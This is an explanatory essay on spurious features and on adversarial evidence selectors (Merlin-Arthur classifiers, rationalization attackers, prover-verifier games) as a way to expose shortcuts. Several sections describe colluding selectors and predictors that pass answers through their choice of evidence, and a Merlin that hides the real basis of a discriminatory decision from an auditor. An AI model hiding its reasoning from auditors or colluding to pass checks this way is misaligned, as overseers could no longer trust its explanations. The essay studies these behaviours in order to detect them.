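# Can an adversarial evidence supplier expose spurious features before a model relies on them?

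## Spurious features, and what it means to expose one

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of several classes. It learns from examples labelled by people, and it can use any property of those examples that helps predict the label. A *spurious feature*, or *shortcut*, predicts the label in the training data but not under the conditions where the classifier will be used. A *core feature* determines or reliably indicates the label wherever the classifier is used. One proposed remedy for shortcuts is to train the classifier against an opponent, a second program that selects misleading evidence from each input to try to provoke a wrong answer. Whether such an opponent can expose a shortcut before the classifier relies on it is partly an empirical question and partly a question of what "expose", "before" and "rely" mean.

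### Waterbirds

The usual test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto landscapes from another. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds in front of a forest. The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one.

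Examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature form a *group*. Waterbirds has four, and Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give their sizes in the training set:

| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
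| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

The 240 landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are *counterexamples*, inputs in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label. A classifier that looked only at the background would get all 240 wrong and still be right on 95% of the training images.

Average accuracy therefore reveals little about what a classifier has learned, so researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues took ResNet-50, a widely used image network already trained on other photographs, and trained it further on Waterbirds. It classified every training image correctly, but on test images its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The average stays high because it weights each group by its share of the training data, so a 40% error rate in a group with a 1.2% share lowers it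 by less than half a percentage point.

The 60.0% depends on how the standard model was trained. The same team's standard model scored 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights and 6.7% after a single pass through the data. More recent runs of standard training on the same architecture score higher. Alavi (2026) reports 74.1% in *Peel, Don't Whack*, and Roder and Schweighofer report 74.9%. A remedy that reaches 80% has therefore gained about five points or more than seventy, depending on the baseline. When Roder and Schweighofer removed all 240 counterexamples from the training set, their standard model dropped from 74.9% to 33.4%.

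Newer and larger models still make errors on the benchmark. Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both images and text, scored 70.6% on its worst group in Roder and Schweighofer's tests, even though it was prompted to ignore the background. SigLIP 2, which matches images to captions, scored 50.9% in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026). Neither model was trained on Waterbirds, so some of these errors may come from uncertainty about which species count as waterbirds rather than from the backgrounds.

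The benchmark is also flawed because the bird tends to be in the middle of the picture. *$A^2$* (2026) compares random and central crops of the images using DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. A small version of DINOv2 scores 32.4% on the worst group with random crops and 78.7% with central ones, and a version with 1.1 billion parameters reaches 94.9% with central crops. A method can therefore do well on Waterbirds by favouring the centre of an image, without having learned to ignore backgrounds.

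### Why standard training uses the background

Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the model does on one example. Since 95% of examples agree with the background rule, any step towards that rule quickly lowers the average loss.

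This explains why a network picks up the background early, but not why it keeps using it. The bird alone determines every label in Waterbirds, so a network could bring its loss to zero without the background. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) traced the persistence to a side effect of the training method. On data that a linear model can separate perfectly, gradient descent with the usual loss drifts towards the smallest weights that still classify every example with a fixed margin. This favours features with large values, which need less weight to reach the margin. In their toy problem, the core feature takes the values ±1 and the shortcut ±10, so a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives the same margin as a weight of 1 on the core feature. The shortcut gets the few counterexamples wrong, but the model can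 in effect memorize them using random noise in the remaining 298 dimensions.

Puli and colleagues trained such a model on 1,000 examples in which the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time. It reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% on test data where the agreement had reversed. Their theorem covers only linear models, though they observed the same behaviour in neural networks. This is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues' finding of perfect training accuracy in every group but poor test accuracy in one. Puli and colleagues also found that loss functions which push all examples towards equal margins reduce the problem on several image and language tasks. Changing the loss function may therefore solve part of the problem without an adversary.

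### Measuring reliance

*Reliance* is the degree to which changing a feature, with the core feature held fixed, changes the model's prediction. On Waterbirds, we can in principle measure it by keeping the bird, swapping the forest for a lake, and comparing the outputs. Worst-group accuracy is only an indirect sign of reliance, since a model can also do badly on waterbirds on land from having trained on just 56 of them.

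Whether a test exposes a shortcut can depend on which output the experimenter compares. Alavi planted eight artificial shortcuts in pictures of cats and dogs, then randomized them one at a time. Counting how often the predicted class flipped revealed none of them in three of five runs, because the seven unchanged shortcuts were enough to keep the prediction the same. Measuring the shift in the model's numerical score revealed all eight. A test that looks only for wrong answers can therefore miss a shortcut when others support the same prediction, and this limitation applies directly to an opponent that succeeds by provoking wrong answers.

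### What counts as spurious

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a compact formal definition. They split the input $z$ into two parts and call them core and spurious if, for the label $y$,

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \;\text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \;\text{ in deployment}.$$

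The symbol $\perp$ means statistical independence, and the bar means "given". Once the core feature is known, the spurious feature provides extra information about the label during training but none afterwards.

The definition works well when the core feature is noisy, but taken literally it excludes the background in Waterbirds, the most famous spurious feature in the literature. As Puli and colleagues point out, the bird determines the label, so the background adds no further information about the label even in the training data, and the first condition does not hold. The easiest repair is to require only that the feature and the label correlate in training, without conditioning on the core feature, which makes the formula match the plain-language definition again.

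Other published definitions differ in more than their formulas. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) sorts them into three families. In the first, a feature is a shortcut if it fails when the data change; in the second, if its link to the label is not causal; and in the third, if it is brittle, meaning that tiny deliberate changes to the input can overturn it. A feature can easily meet one of these definitions but not another. A forest behind a bird, for example, is not brittle in this sense. A non-causal link can also be dependable. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight, which both follow the phase of the moon, so either predicts the other although neither causes it.

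Li and colleagues find that all three families share two traits, which are that shortcuts are easy to learn and that they are wrong. Their own definition compares two features by the errors a given model makes when the features conflict. Awkwardly, this definition implies that every partly accurate classifier has a shortcut wherever a core feature exists, so "shortcut" means nearly the same thing as "error".

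In practice, few researchers use a causal definition. Bell and Wang reviewed the literature and found four working standards for calling a feature spurious. Three apply to the background in Waterbirds: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new photographs, and a person identifying birds would not use it. The fourth, that using the feature does harm, applies in higher-stakes applications.

Two surveys from 2024 disagree about what makes a feature spurious, and the disagreement matters for the opponent. *The Clever Hans Mirage* defines a spurious attribute as a non-predictive one that occurs in more than one class, which presupposes counterexamples. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects to definitions of this type because a perfect correlation can still be spurious. The objection seems right. If every waterbird in the training set stood on water, the background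 would be just as misleading later and harder to catch. The second survey defines spuriousness relative to the task, so if the aim were to classify habitats, the bird would be the spurious feature.

### Where the correlation comes from

A *dataset correlation* is a link between a spurious feature and the label in the training data itself. It may reflect the world, as when waterbirds spend their time near water, or how someone collected the data, as when one photographer signed all the waterbird pictures.

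A *model-added correlation* is absent from the data and arises from how one program selects evidence for another. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which a selector picks a short passage from a text and a predictor classifies the text from that passage alone. In one example, the selector picks a full stop out of a favourable beer review. Full stops occur in both favourable and unfavourable reviews. But if the selector picks them only from favourable ones, the predictor can learn that a full stop means "favourable", and the pair will score well even though full stops are unrelated to the quality of the beer.

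Liu and colleagues call the example cherry-picked. Their broader evidence is an experiment in which a predictor trained on random tenths of each review reached about 95% accuracy in training, while a predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% on the same fragments. This shows how readily a predictor learns meaningless patterns. It is weaker evidence for a code between two programs, because the selection was random and the high accuracy did not extend to new reviews, as one would expect if the predictor had memorized the training fragments.

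The distinction matters for judging an opponent. Every unfavourable review contains a full stop, so an opponent can pick it and provoke an error at once. The opponent may not be able to do this with a dataset correlation, because if no landbird in the data stands on water, none of the landbird images gives it water to pick.

### Exposure, and three meanings of "before"

*Exposure* means producing evidence that a feature is spurious, in a form that the training procedure or a person can use. Showing that a classifier relies on the feature is not enough. For example, showing that a classifier uses the background exposes a shortcut only to a person who knows, or a procedure that assumes, that the background should not count. Training data alone generally cannot supply that knowledge because, as Alavi explains, two different causal accounts of the world can generate exactly the same training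 data but differ on which feature will remain reliable. It has to come from a person's judgement, a second source of data or an assumption built into the method.

Spurious features can be exposed before training starts. At that point there is no classifier to provoke into errors, so the evidence has to come from the data or from people who know the subject. For Waterbirds, counting the examples in each of the four groups is enough to raise suspicion, provided that someone has labeled the backgrounds.

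Exposure can also happen during training, before the classifier's reliance on a feature is fixed. An opponent works at this stage, but it can mislead the classifier only through a feature to which the classifier already gives some weight. Exposure therefore comes after reliance has begun, and it succeeds if the classifier is corrected before that reliance becomes fixed. The classifier may learn the shortcut first. Li and colleagues trained a network on coloured digits and found that it learned colour, the shortcut, almost at once, while the shape of the digit came to dominate only later.

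The last opportunity to expose a spurious feature comes after training but before deployment. The model already relies on the feature by then, but a test such as swapping image backgrounds can reveal this in time for someone to retrain the model or withhold it. This prevents harm in use, though it achieves much less than preventing the reliance.

### What the remedies ask for

The idea of training against an opponent comes from the min-max game, in which one player chooses $\theta$ to make a quantity small and the other chooses $a$ to make the same quantity large:

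$$\min_\theta \max_a L(\theta, a).$$

Suppose one classifier uses only the background, and another uses only the bird and errs on 10% of the images in every group. The background classifier has the lower average error on the training images, 5% against 10%, so standard training favors it. Now suppose an opponent chooses which group the classifiers are scored on. It can raise the background classifier's error to 100% by choosing waterbirds on land, but the bird classifier's error stays at 10% whichever group it chooses. A learner that minimizes worst-case error therefore selects the bird classifier. In practice, the learner and the opponent take turns making small adjustments in response to each other, and no general theorem guarantees that they settle on the best solution for neural networks.

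Adversarial evidence selection, as in the Merlin-Arthur classifier, requires an opponent that picks parts of each input to make the classifier output a wrong label. Group robustness methods such as Group DRO, which uses the game just described, need a group label for each training example. Explanation-based regularization, which penalizes a classifier for using the wrong parts of an input, needs annotations of which parts are irrelevant.

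## The case for an opponent that selects misleading evidence

### Collusion between a selector and a predictor

The misleading selector comes from research on classifiers that show the evidence for their answers. In 2016 Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola introduced the selector-predictor pair described above. Both networks train to make the predictor as accurate as possible. The design is appealing because the predictor receives only the selected passage, or *rationale*, so it cannot have used any word outside it.

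But the selector reads the other words, so it can signal the answer through its choice of passage, as in the full-stop example. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme case, in which the selector picks a comma from every text of one class and a full stop from every text of the other. The predictor is then always right, so high accuracy cannot rule out a model-added correlation.

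Chang and colleagues added a rival selector. For the class "positive", for example, they train three networks. The first selector works on positive reviews and the rival on negative reviews, and each picks a passage meant to look like evidence for "positive". A discriminator then predicts which kind of review the passage came from. The first selector is trained to help the discriminator predict correctly, and the rival is trained to mislead it. Another three networks are trained the same way for "negative".

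They analysed a simplified version in which words occur independently of each other and the selectors pick each word independently. The rival's best reply is then to copy the helpful selector as closely as its own texts allow. For each word $i$,

$$q_i = \min\{p_i,\, Q_i\},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of positive reviews from which the helpful selector picks the word, $Q_i$ is the share of negative reviews that contain it, and $q_i$ is the share of negative reviews from which the rival picks it. Almost every negative review contains a full stop, so the rival can match any code that uses full stops. If "delicious" occurs in only 2% of negative reviews, the rival can match it only 2% of the time. The helpful selector therefore does best with words that are much more common in positive reviews than in negative ones.

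The standard test data for this line of work come from BeerAdvocate, a website whose users rate a beer's appearance, aroma and palate separately. Annotators have marked the words that justify each rating in some reviews. An F1 score combines the share of the selector's words that the annotators marked with the share of marked words that the selector found. With about a tenth of each review selected, the rival raised F1 from 56.2 to 59.9 on appearance and from 47.5 to 50.9 on palate, but lowered it from 57.3 to 40.1 on aroma. Chang and colleagues suggest that the marked aroma passages often mix praise and criticism, while their method looks for one or the other.

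### Who moves first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) takes the idea from complexity theory, where a weak but trustworthy verifier questions a powerful but untrustworthy prover. The paper's prover argues for "yes" on every input, so it helps the verifier when "yes" is right and misleads it otherwise.

The paper compares eight versions of the game, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and when the players see the input. If the verifier sees the input before choosing its strategy, it can adopt the strategy "give the right answer to this input" and never learn to check anything. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages, since any informative message would also help the verifier reject false claims. The game works when the verifier commits first and the input appears afterwards.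 In that version, the players reach an equilibrium if and only if the verifier accepts every true claim, given the right proof, and no proof can make it accept a false one. When both players commit at once, such a protocol is still an equilibrium, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover.

In one experiment the inputs were small grids of red and blue pixels, each with one plus sign whose colour decided the answer. The verifier could see only part of the grid, and the prover told it where to look. After training, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and let the prover go on improving. The verifier still accepted every true claim and rejected every false one. When they optimized the messages directly, without a prover network, it rejected 99% of false claims. A verifier that had trained with a purely cooperative prover accepted all of them. (Their table labels this measure precision,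 but a verifier that accepts every true claim cannot have zero precision, so the figures make sense only as the share of false claims rejected.)

With any adversarial selector, the result depends on whether the classifier or the opponent adapts last. A classifier that has adapted to one opponent may have learned only that opponent's patterns of selection. Freezing the classifier and giving the opponent more time to find misleading evidence is a much harder test.

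### The boat and the island

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes the most developed version of the idea, a classifier with three players named after Arthurian characters. Merlin picks part of an input to help Arthur name the right class, while Morgana picks part of an input to make him name a wrong one. Arthur sees one selected part at a time, does not know who sent it, and either names a class or answers "don't know". *Completeness* is how often Arthur is right on Merlin's evidence, and *soundness* is how often he avoids naming a wrong class on Morgana's.

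Their example is a set of photographs of boats and islands in which sea and sky occur equally often in both classes.

1. Merlin sends a patch of sea from every boat picture and a patch of sky from every island picture. Arthur learns that sea means "boat" and sky means "island", and is always right.
2. Morgana sends a patch of sky from a boat picture, and Arthur answers "island". Sea from an island picture works just as well.
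3. Arthur cannot tell Morgana's patches from Merlin's, so the only way to avoid these errors is to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky.
4. Merlin's old patches no longer produce right answers. Merlin switches to patches that occur in only one class, such as a piece of a hull, which Morgana cannot find in a picture of an island.

The third step would be impossible without the "don't know" option. If Arthur had to name a class for a patch of sky, Morgana could make either answer wrong by sending the same patch from an image of the other class, so he would have no reason to prefer either answer.

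Morgana can only hide parts of an image and cannot alter what remains, unlike the better-known adversaries that make tiny changes to pixels.

### Training the three players

Arthur is a neural network that outputs a probability for each class and one for "don't know". Merlin and Morgana each choose a mask $s$ that keeps at most $k$ pixels of the image $x$ and replaces the rest with a fixed or random value. If $c(x)$ is the true class and the index 0 stands for "don't know", the two losses are

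$$L_M = -\log A(s \cdot x)_{c(x)}, \qquad L_{\widehat M} = -\log\big(A(s \cdot x)_0 + A(s \cdot x)_{c(x)}\big).$$

The first is small only if Arthur names the right class on Merlin's mask. The second is small if Arthur either names the right class or abstains on Morgana's. Merlin minimizes $L_M$, Morgana maximizes $L_{\widehat M}$, and Arthur minimizes a weighted sum of the two:

$$L = (1-\gamma)\,L_M + \gamma\,L_{\widehat M}.$$

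The weight $\gamma$ sets how heavily Arthur is penalized for being fooled by Morgana relative to failing to use Merlin's help. Suppose Merlin sends a patch of sky from an island picture and Morgana sends the same patch from a boat picture. Arthur gives "island" a probability of 0.7, "boat" 0.2 and "don't know" 0.1. The Merlin loss is then 0.36 and the Morgana loss is 1.20. If Arthur shifts 0.6 from "island" to "don't know", the Merlin loss rises to 2.30 and the Morgana loss falls to 0.11. With $\gamma = 0.75$, the weighted sum falls from 0.99 to 0.65, so training pushes Arthur to abstain. With $\gamma = 0.25$, it rises from 0.57 to 1.75, and the collusion survives. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore set $\gamma$ above 0.5 when they want good soundness.

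Arthur first trains alone on complete images, so it could learn a shortcut before Morgana chooses any masks. In each round after that, Merlin and Morgana choose masks for the training images, and Arthur takes a step to reduce the weighted loss on the masked images. If the selectors are networks, they then take a step to improve their own objectives while Arthur stays fixed. Arthur also makes a pass over the complete images.

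The selectors can be optimizers instead of networks. An optimizer searches for the best mask afresh on every image, which is slower but makes Morgana more dependable. When Arthur becomes hard to fool, a Morgana network has little left to learn from and tends to diverge. If Arthur then develops a new weakness, the network takes a while to recover, whereas an optimizer can find the weakness at once.

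### A guarantee for almost all of the data

The *precision* of a feature is the share of inputs containing it that belong to the class it is used to indicate. A patch of sky in the boat-and-island pictures has a precision of 0.5, and a piece of hull has a precision of 1. We can rarely measure precision directly for real photographs, because a patch large enough to identify a boat almost never appears twice in a dataset. Completeness and soundness are easy to measure on test data, and Wäldchen and colleagues prove that these two measures can be used in place of precision under certain conditions.

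Their first theorem assumes two classes, written $1$ and $-1$, and a perfect Morgana. For a given Merlin $M$, define

$$\epsilon_M = \min_{A}\,\max_{\widehat M}\; \mathbb{P}_x\big[A(M(x)) \neq c(x) \;\text{ or }\; A(\widehat M(x)) = -c(x)\big].$$

The quantity $\epsilon_M$ is the share of inputs on which the best possible Arthur fails against the best possible Morgana, either by missing the right answer on Merlin's evidence or by giving a wrong answer on Morgana's. The theorem states that all of Merlin's features have a precision of 1 on the data that remains after removing some share of at most $\epsilon_M$.

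To prove this, we take the best Arthur and discard every input on which he fails. Suppose a feature that Merlin sends from a remaining boat picture also occurs in a remaining island picture. Arthur answers "boat" to this feature, so Morgana could have sent it from the island picture and fooled him. We would then have already discarded the island picture, so no remaining island picture can contain the feature.

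The argument requires Arthur to judge Morgana's evidence on its own. In the debate design that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, the judge hears both sides together, which can let Merlin and Arthur succeed using uninformative features. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a dataset in which one class contains the number pairs (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and so on, and the other contains (3, 2), (5, 4), (7, 6) and so on. Apart from the numbers at the two ends, each number occurs once in each class, so it does not indicate the class by itself. Merlin always shows the smaller number of a pair, and Arthur chooses the pair with the largest sum that contains every number shown. For (3, 4), Merlin shows the 3, which fits (3, 2) and (3, 4), and Arthur correctly chooses (3, 4). Morgana can add only the 4, which confirms the choice. Given only Morgana's 4, Arthur would choose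 (5, 4), which is in the wrong class.

### Why the discarded inputs matter

A guarantee for the whole dataset would be more convenient, but discarding a few inputs can make a large difference to precision. Wäldchen and colleagues show this with 14 images of six different fish and six different fruits. The first class has six images with one fish each and one image with all six fruits. The second has six images with one fruit each and one with all six fish.

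Merlin sends a fish from images in the first class and a fruit from images in the second where possible, and Arthur answers accordingly. This strategy fails on only two images, the one full of fruits and the one full of fish, which are also the only images on which Morgana can fool Arthur. Completeness and soundness are therefore both 6/7, or about 86%. Yet each individual fish has a precision of only 0.5, which is chance level, because it occurs once in each class.

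Morgana loses here because the evidence is spread over many images in one class and packed into one image in the other. Morgana can fool Arthur with any of the six fish, but only on a single image. *Asymmetric feature correlation*, written $\kappa$, measures this imbalance. For a set of features $F$, a feature $z$ from that set and a class $l$, the ratio

$$\kappa_l(z, F) = \frac{\mathbb{P}[\,x \text{ contains } z \mid x \text{ in the other class},\ x \text{ contains some feature of } F\,]}{\mathbb{P}[\,x \text{ contains } z \mid x \text{ in class } l,\ x \text{ contains some feature of } F\,]}$$

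compares how tightly the features cluster in the two classes. In the first class, a given fish occurs in one of the six images with fish. In the second, it occurs in the only image with fish. The ratio is 1 divided by 1/6, which is 6. To obtain $\kappa$, take the feature with the highest ratio in each input of class $l$ that contains any feature of $F$, average over those inputs, and choose the class and the set $F$ that make the average largest.

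### The bound for imperfect players

The second theorem covers the whole dataset and allows all three players to be imperfect. Merlin's average precision is at least

$$1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s/\alpha}{1 - \epsilon_c + \kappa\,\epsilon_s/(\alpha B)}.$$

The symbols are as follows:

- $\epsilon_c$ is the completeness error, the share of inputs on which Arthur is not right with Merlin's evidence, in whichever class is worse.
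- $\epsilon_s$ is the soundness error, the share of inputs on which Morgana gets a wrong class out of Arthur, again in the worse class.
- $\kappa$ is the asymmetric feature correlation.
- $\alpha$ is Morgana's *relative success rate*. Among inputs that contain a feature with which Merlin convinces Arthur, it compares how often Morgana succeeds with how often Merlin does.
- $B$ is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller.

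The reasoning behind the formula resembles the proof of the first theorem. Merlin's successful features cover at least a share $1 - \epsilon_c$ of their own class. They can cover only a small share of the other class, because otherwise Morgana would use them more often, so they are good evidence as a set. The factor $\kappa$ limits how much worse an individual feature can be than the set, and $\alpha$ corrects for features that Morgana failed to find.

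Suppose Arthur fails on 5% of Merlin's evidence and falls for 2% of Morgana's, and that the classes are equally large. With $\epsilon_c = 0.05$, $\epsilon_s = 0.02$ and $\alpha = B = 1$, the bound depends on $\kappa$ like this:

| $\kappa$ | Guaranteed average precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 39 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.27 |

At 0.5, the features may be worthless, so at these error rates the bound guarantees nothing once $\kappa$ reaches about 39. The bound depends on $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ only through the ratio $\kappa/\alpha$, so if Morgana succeeds a tenth as often as Merlin, this weakens the guarantee as much as a tenfold increase in $\kappa$.

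In the fish and fruit example, ignoring $\kappa$ gives a false guarantee. Both errors are 1/7, so setting $\kappa = 1$ in the formula gives a guaranteed precision of 0.71, but the true precision is 0.5. The correct value, $\kappa = 6$, gives a valid but loose lower bound of 0.36.

The guarantee also covers only the average precision. An average of 0.93 means that at least about 65% of Merlin's selections have a precision of 0.8 or more, but the theorem does not rule out lower precision among the rest.

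### Is it hard to exploit asymmetric features?

Calculating $\kappa$ for a realistic dataset is very difficult. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that it cannot exceed the number of features in a single input, but this limit is too loose to be useful. If the features are image patches of a fixed size, the limit is roughly the number of pixels. For a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, this would lower the guaranteed precision in the example above to 0.01. If any set of pixels counts as a feature, the limit grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

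A follow-up argument is meant to make $\kappa$ harmless without measuring it. In *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023), a dishonest Merlin and Arthur work together to use the least informative evidence they can while keeping completeness and soundness high. The paper proves that this task is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm solves every instance unless P = NP.

The proof takes a standard NP-hard problem, finding the $k$ people in a network with the most friendships among themselves, and turns it into a dataset. Each person becomes an input outside the class, and each friendship becomes two inputs inside the class that share two possible pieces of evidence. One piece occurs only in those two inputs, so its precision is 1. The other also occurs in the inputs for the two friends, which makes it uninformative, with a precision of 0.5. The colluders want to use the uninformative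 pieces as often as possible, but each one exposes two people's inputs to Morgana, and soundness allows only $k$ exposed inputs in total. They therefore need to find those $k$ people. If a further conjecture about dense networks holds, no efficient algorithm can guarantee to come within a factor of about $m^{1/8}$ of the worst possible deception, where $m$ is the number of possible pieces of evidence.

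Wäldchen cautions that the result concerns the worst case. Training a classifier is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet neural networks are routinely trained in practice. To collude, Merlin and Arthur need to succeed only on the dataset they are given. A better reason for optimism may be that they have to learn their code from training examples and then use it on new ones. An intricate set of features that happens to be asymmetric in the training data will often fail on test data, which lowers the measured completeness or soundness.

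None of this helps with $\alpha$. Computational difficulty can also hinder Morgana. Wäldchen and colleagues describe a dataset in which each image in one class has only $k$ non-zero pixels, whose values add up to a fixed sum. Each of these images has a partner in the other class that contains the same pixels among many other non-zero ones. For an image in the first class, Merlin shows the $k$ pixels and Arthur checks their sum. Morgana would have to find $k$ pixels with the right sum in the partner image, which is another NP-hard problem. Arthur then classifies perfectly using features that occur just as often in the wrong class.

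Wäldchen and colleagues expect such cases to be rare and assume that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ both stay within a modest constant. In practice, Morgana's algorithm should be at least as powerful as Merlin's. This is easy to arrange during training, when the same team controls both selectors. It is harder in the audits Wäldchen and colleagues have in mind, where a regulator uses its own Morgana to test a company's hiring system and may have far less computing power than the company.

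### Paying Merlin to hide the evidence

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether the opponent prevents collusion by trying to provoke it. They used census records with columns such as education, working hours and sex, and trained Arthur to accept only men, simulating a discriminatory hiring system. Merlin could send one column per person. They then added a penalty $\beta$ to Merlin's loss for sending "sex", which gave Merlin an incentive to hide the real basis of the decision.

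| Weight on soundness $\gamma$ | Penalty $\beta$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Merlin sends "sex", and Arthur discriminates successfully |
| 0 | 3.5 | Merlin sends "education" for men and "working hours" for women, and Arthur still discriminates |
| 0.67 | 3.5 | Merlin sends "sex" again and accepts the penalty |
| 0.67 | 10 | Merlin hides "sex", and accuracy falls to 0.45 |

The second row shows the same kind of code as the comma and full stop. Everyone has an education and working hours, so Arthur learns the person's sex mostly from which column Merlin chooses. Morgana can break the code by swapping the columns. Once soundness counts, Merlin has to either reveal the real reason or stop helping Arthur to discriminate. The data contained equal numbers of men and women, so 0.45 is close to guessing.

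Six popular explanation methods, which score how much each input contributed to a prediction, failed a similar test. For each method, Wäldchen and colleagues trained a standard network to predict sex while keeping the "sex" column out of that method's explanations. The networks reached about 98% accuracy, and none of the methods strongly highlighted the column.

The low accuracy in the last row of the table is partly due to how little Merlin could send. A standard network without the "sex" column still predicted sex with 75% accuracy from the remaining columns, so those columns contain some information about sex. An Arthur that saw several columns at once might have recovered more of it.

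### Testing the bound on handwritten digits

Testing the bound itself requires data simple enough that precision can be measured directly. Wäldchen and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and trained the three players to tell 2 from 4 and 6 from 9. They estimated the precision of each of Merlin's selections by finding every image that contained the same pixels. One selection from a 4, for example, occurred in 13 images, all of them 4s.

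The measured precision was always above the bound, and close to it with larger masks. With very small masks the bound fell sharply, partly because Arthur tended to stop identifying one of the two digits, which greatly reduces completeness in the worse class. The bound was also too low when Merlin was a network and Morgana an optimizer, because Merlin had to rely on its training while Morgana could search each test image directly.

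These results are consistent with small values of $\kappa/\alpha$, but they are a weak test because the two pairs of digits may contain no strongly asymmetric features. A dataset that does contain such features would be a stronger test.

Comparing results with and without Morgana gives stronger evidence. On five digits, Merlin and Arthur alone kept the error rate low even with tiny masks, although the selected pixels became less informative. Wäldchen and colleagues calculated a lower limit on how much information passed through the choice of mask instead of its content. With Morgana present and a soundness error below 5%, this limit fell to zero and the error rate rose for small masks, which indicates that some of the cooperative pair's accuracy had come from the choice of mask rather than the pixels in it.

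### An attacker for text

Liu and colleagues, whose full-stop example and random-fragment experiment appeared above, use a similar opponent for text in their method, A2I. It adds an attacker to the cooperative pair. The attacker selects words that make the predictor name the wrong class, and the predictor is trained to give every class equal probability when it sees those words.

Without this correction, the attacker had a success rate that the A2I paper calls remarkably high. With it, the rate was around 50%. That is as low as one can reasonably expect, because the predictor has no "don't know" option and must choose one of two classes even on neutral words, where half of its answers will be wrong. A 50% soundness error would be disastrous for Arthur, so one cannot compare the two systems on this measure or use A2I's success rate in the bound.

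The selected words also moved closer to those that people had marked. With about a tenth of each review selected, the F1 scores on the beer reviews and on a set of hotel reviews were:

| Reviews | Cooperative pair | With A2I |
|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 |
| Beer, aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 |
| Beer, palate | 58.7 | 62.0 |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 | 51.7 |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 | 47.1 |
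| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 |

Longer selections from the beer reviews gave gains of 0.9 to 7.6 points. Liu and colleagues also added the attacker to a stronger cooperative system, in which the selector and the predictor share part of their network. The gains there were smaller, at 1.8 to 6.9 points on beer reviews and 0.2 to 2.9 on hotel reviews.

The text experiments all used a single random seed, so the results don't show directly how much scores vary between runs. The graph experiments used five seeds, and one gain there was from 36.4 to 40.0, with standard deviations of 3.8 and 2.5. A gain of less than a point on a hotel dataset could easily be noise. But the attacker improved F1 in all 24 comparisons that used this kind of text network, which would be surprising if it had no effect.

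The evidence is also narrower than the number of comparisons suggests. The hotel scores for the plain cooperative pair come from an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, so the largest gain in the table, on hotel service, compares a new run with an older published score. Nearly all the beer reviews with marked words are positive. For appearance, 923 are positive and 13 are negative.

### Correlations already in the data

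Liu and colleagues wanted to study the correlations that a selector adds, so they used a version of the beer reviews from which Lei and colleagues had removed the known spurious correlations. Their results therefore do not show that an attacker can remove a correlation that was already in the data.

One of their own calculations suggests that it would not. An obvious worry about A2I is that the attacker might select genuine evidence, such as a word of praise in a mostly negative review, and so teach the predictor to ignore praise. Liu and colleagues show that this does little harm as long as praise is more common in positive reviews. If it occurs in a share $P_1$ of positive reviews and $P_2$ of negative ones, and the classes are equally large, the predictor's confidence that praise means "positive" settles at

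$$1 - \frac{P_2}{2(P_1 + P_2)},$$

which is at least 0.75 whenever $P_1 \geq P_2$. But the formula contains only frequencies, so it protects a shortcut just as well. In Waterbirds, water is behind 95% of the waterbirds and 5% of the landbirds. With classes of equal size, an attacker that found water in every landbird picture containing it would still leave the predictor 97.5% confident that water means "waterbird".

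The census experiment had the same limit. Wäldchen and colleagues had removed two columns, "marital status" and "relationship", because they are so closely linked to sex. When the columns were put back, Merlin could, under the heavier penalty, hide "sex" and still help Arthur to discriminate with 71% accuracy, mostly by sending "relationship". Morgana could not stop this, because the column does indicate a person's sex and is therefore good evidence by the theorem's standard.

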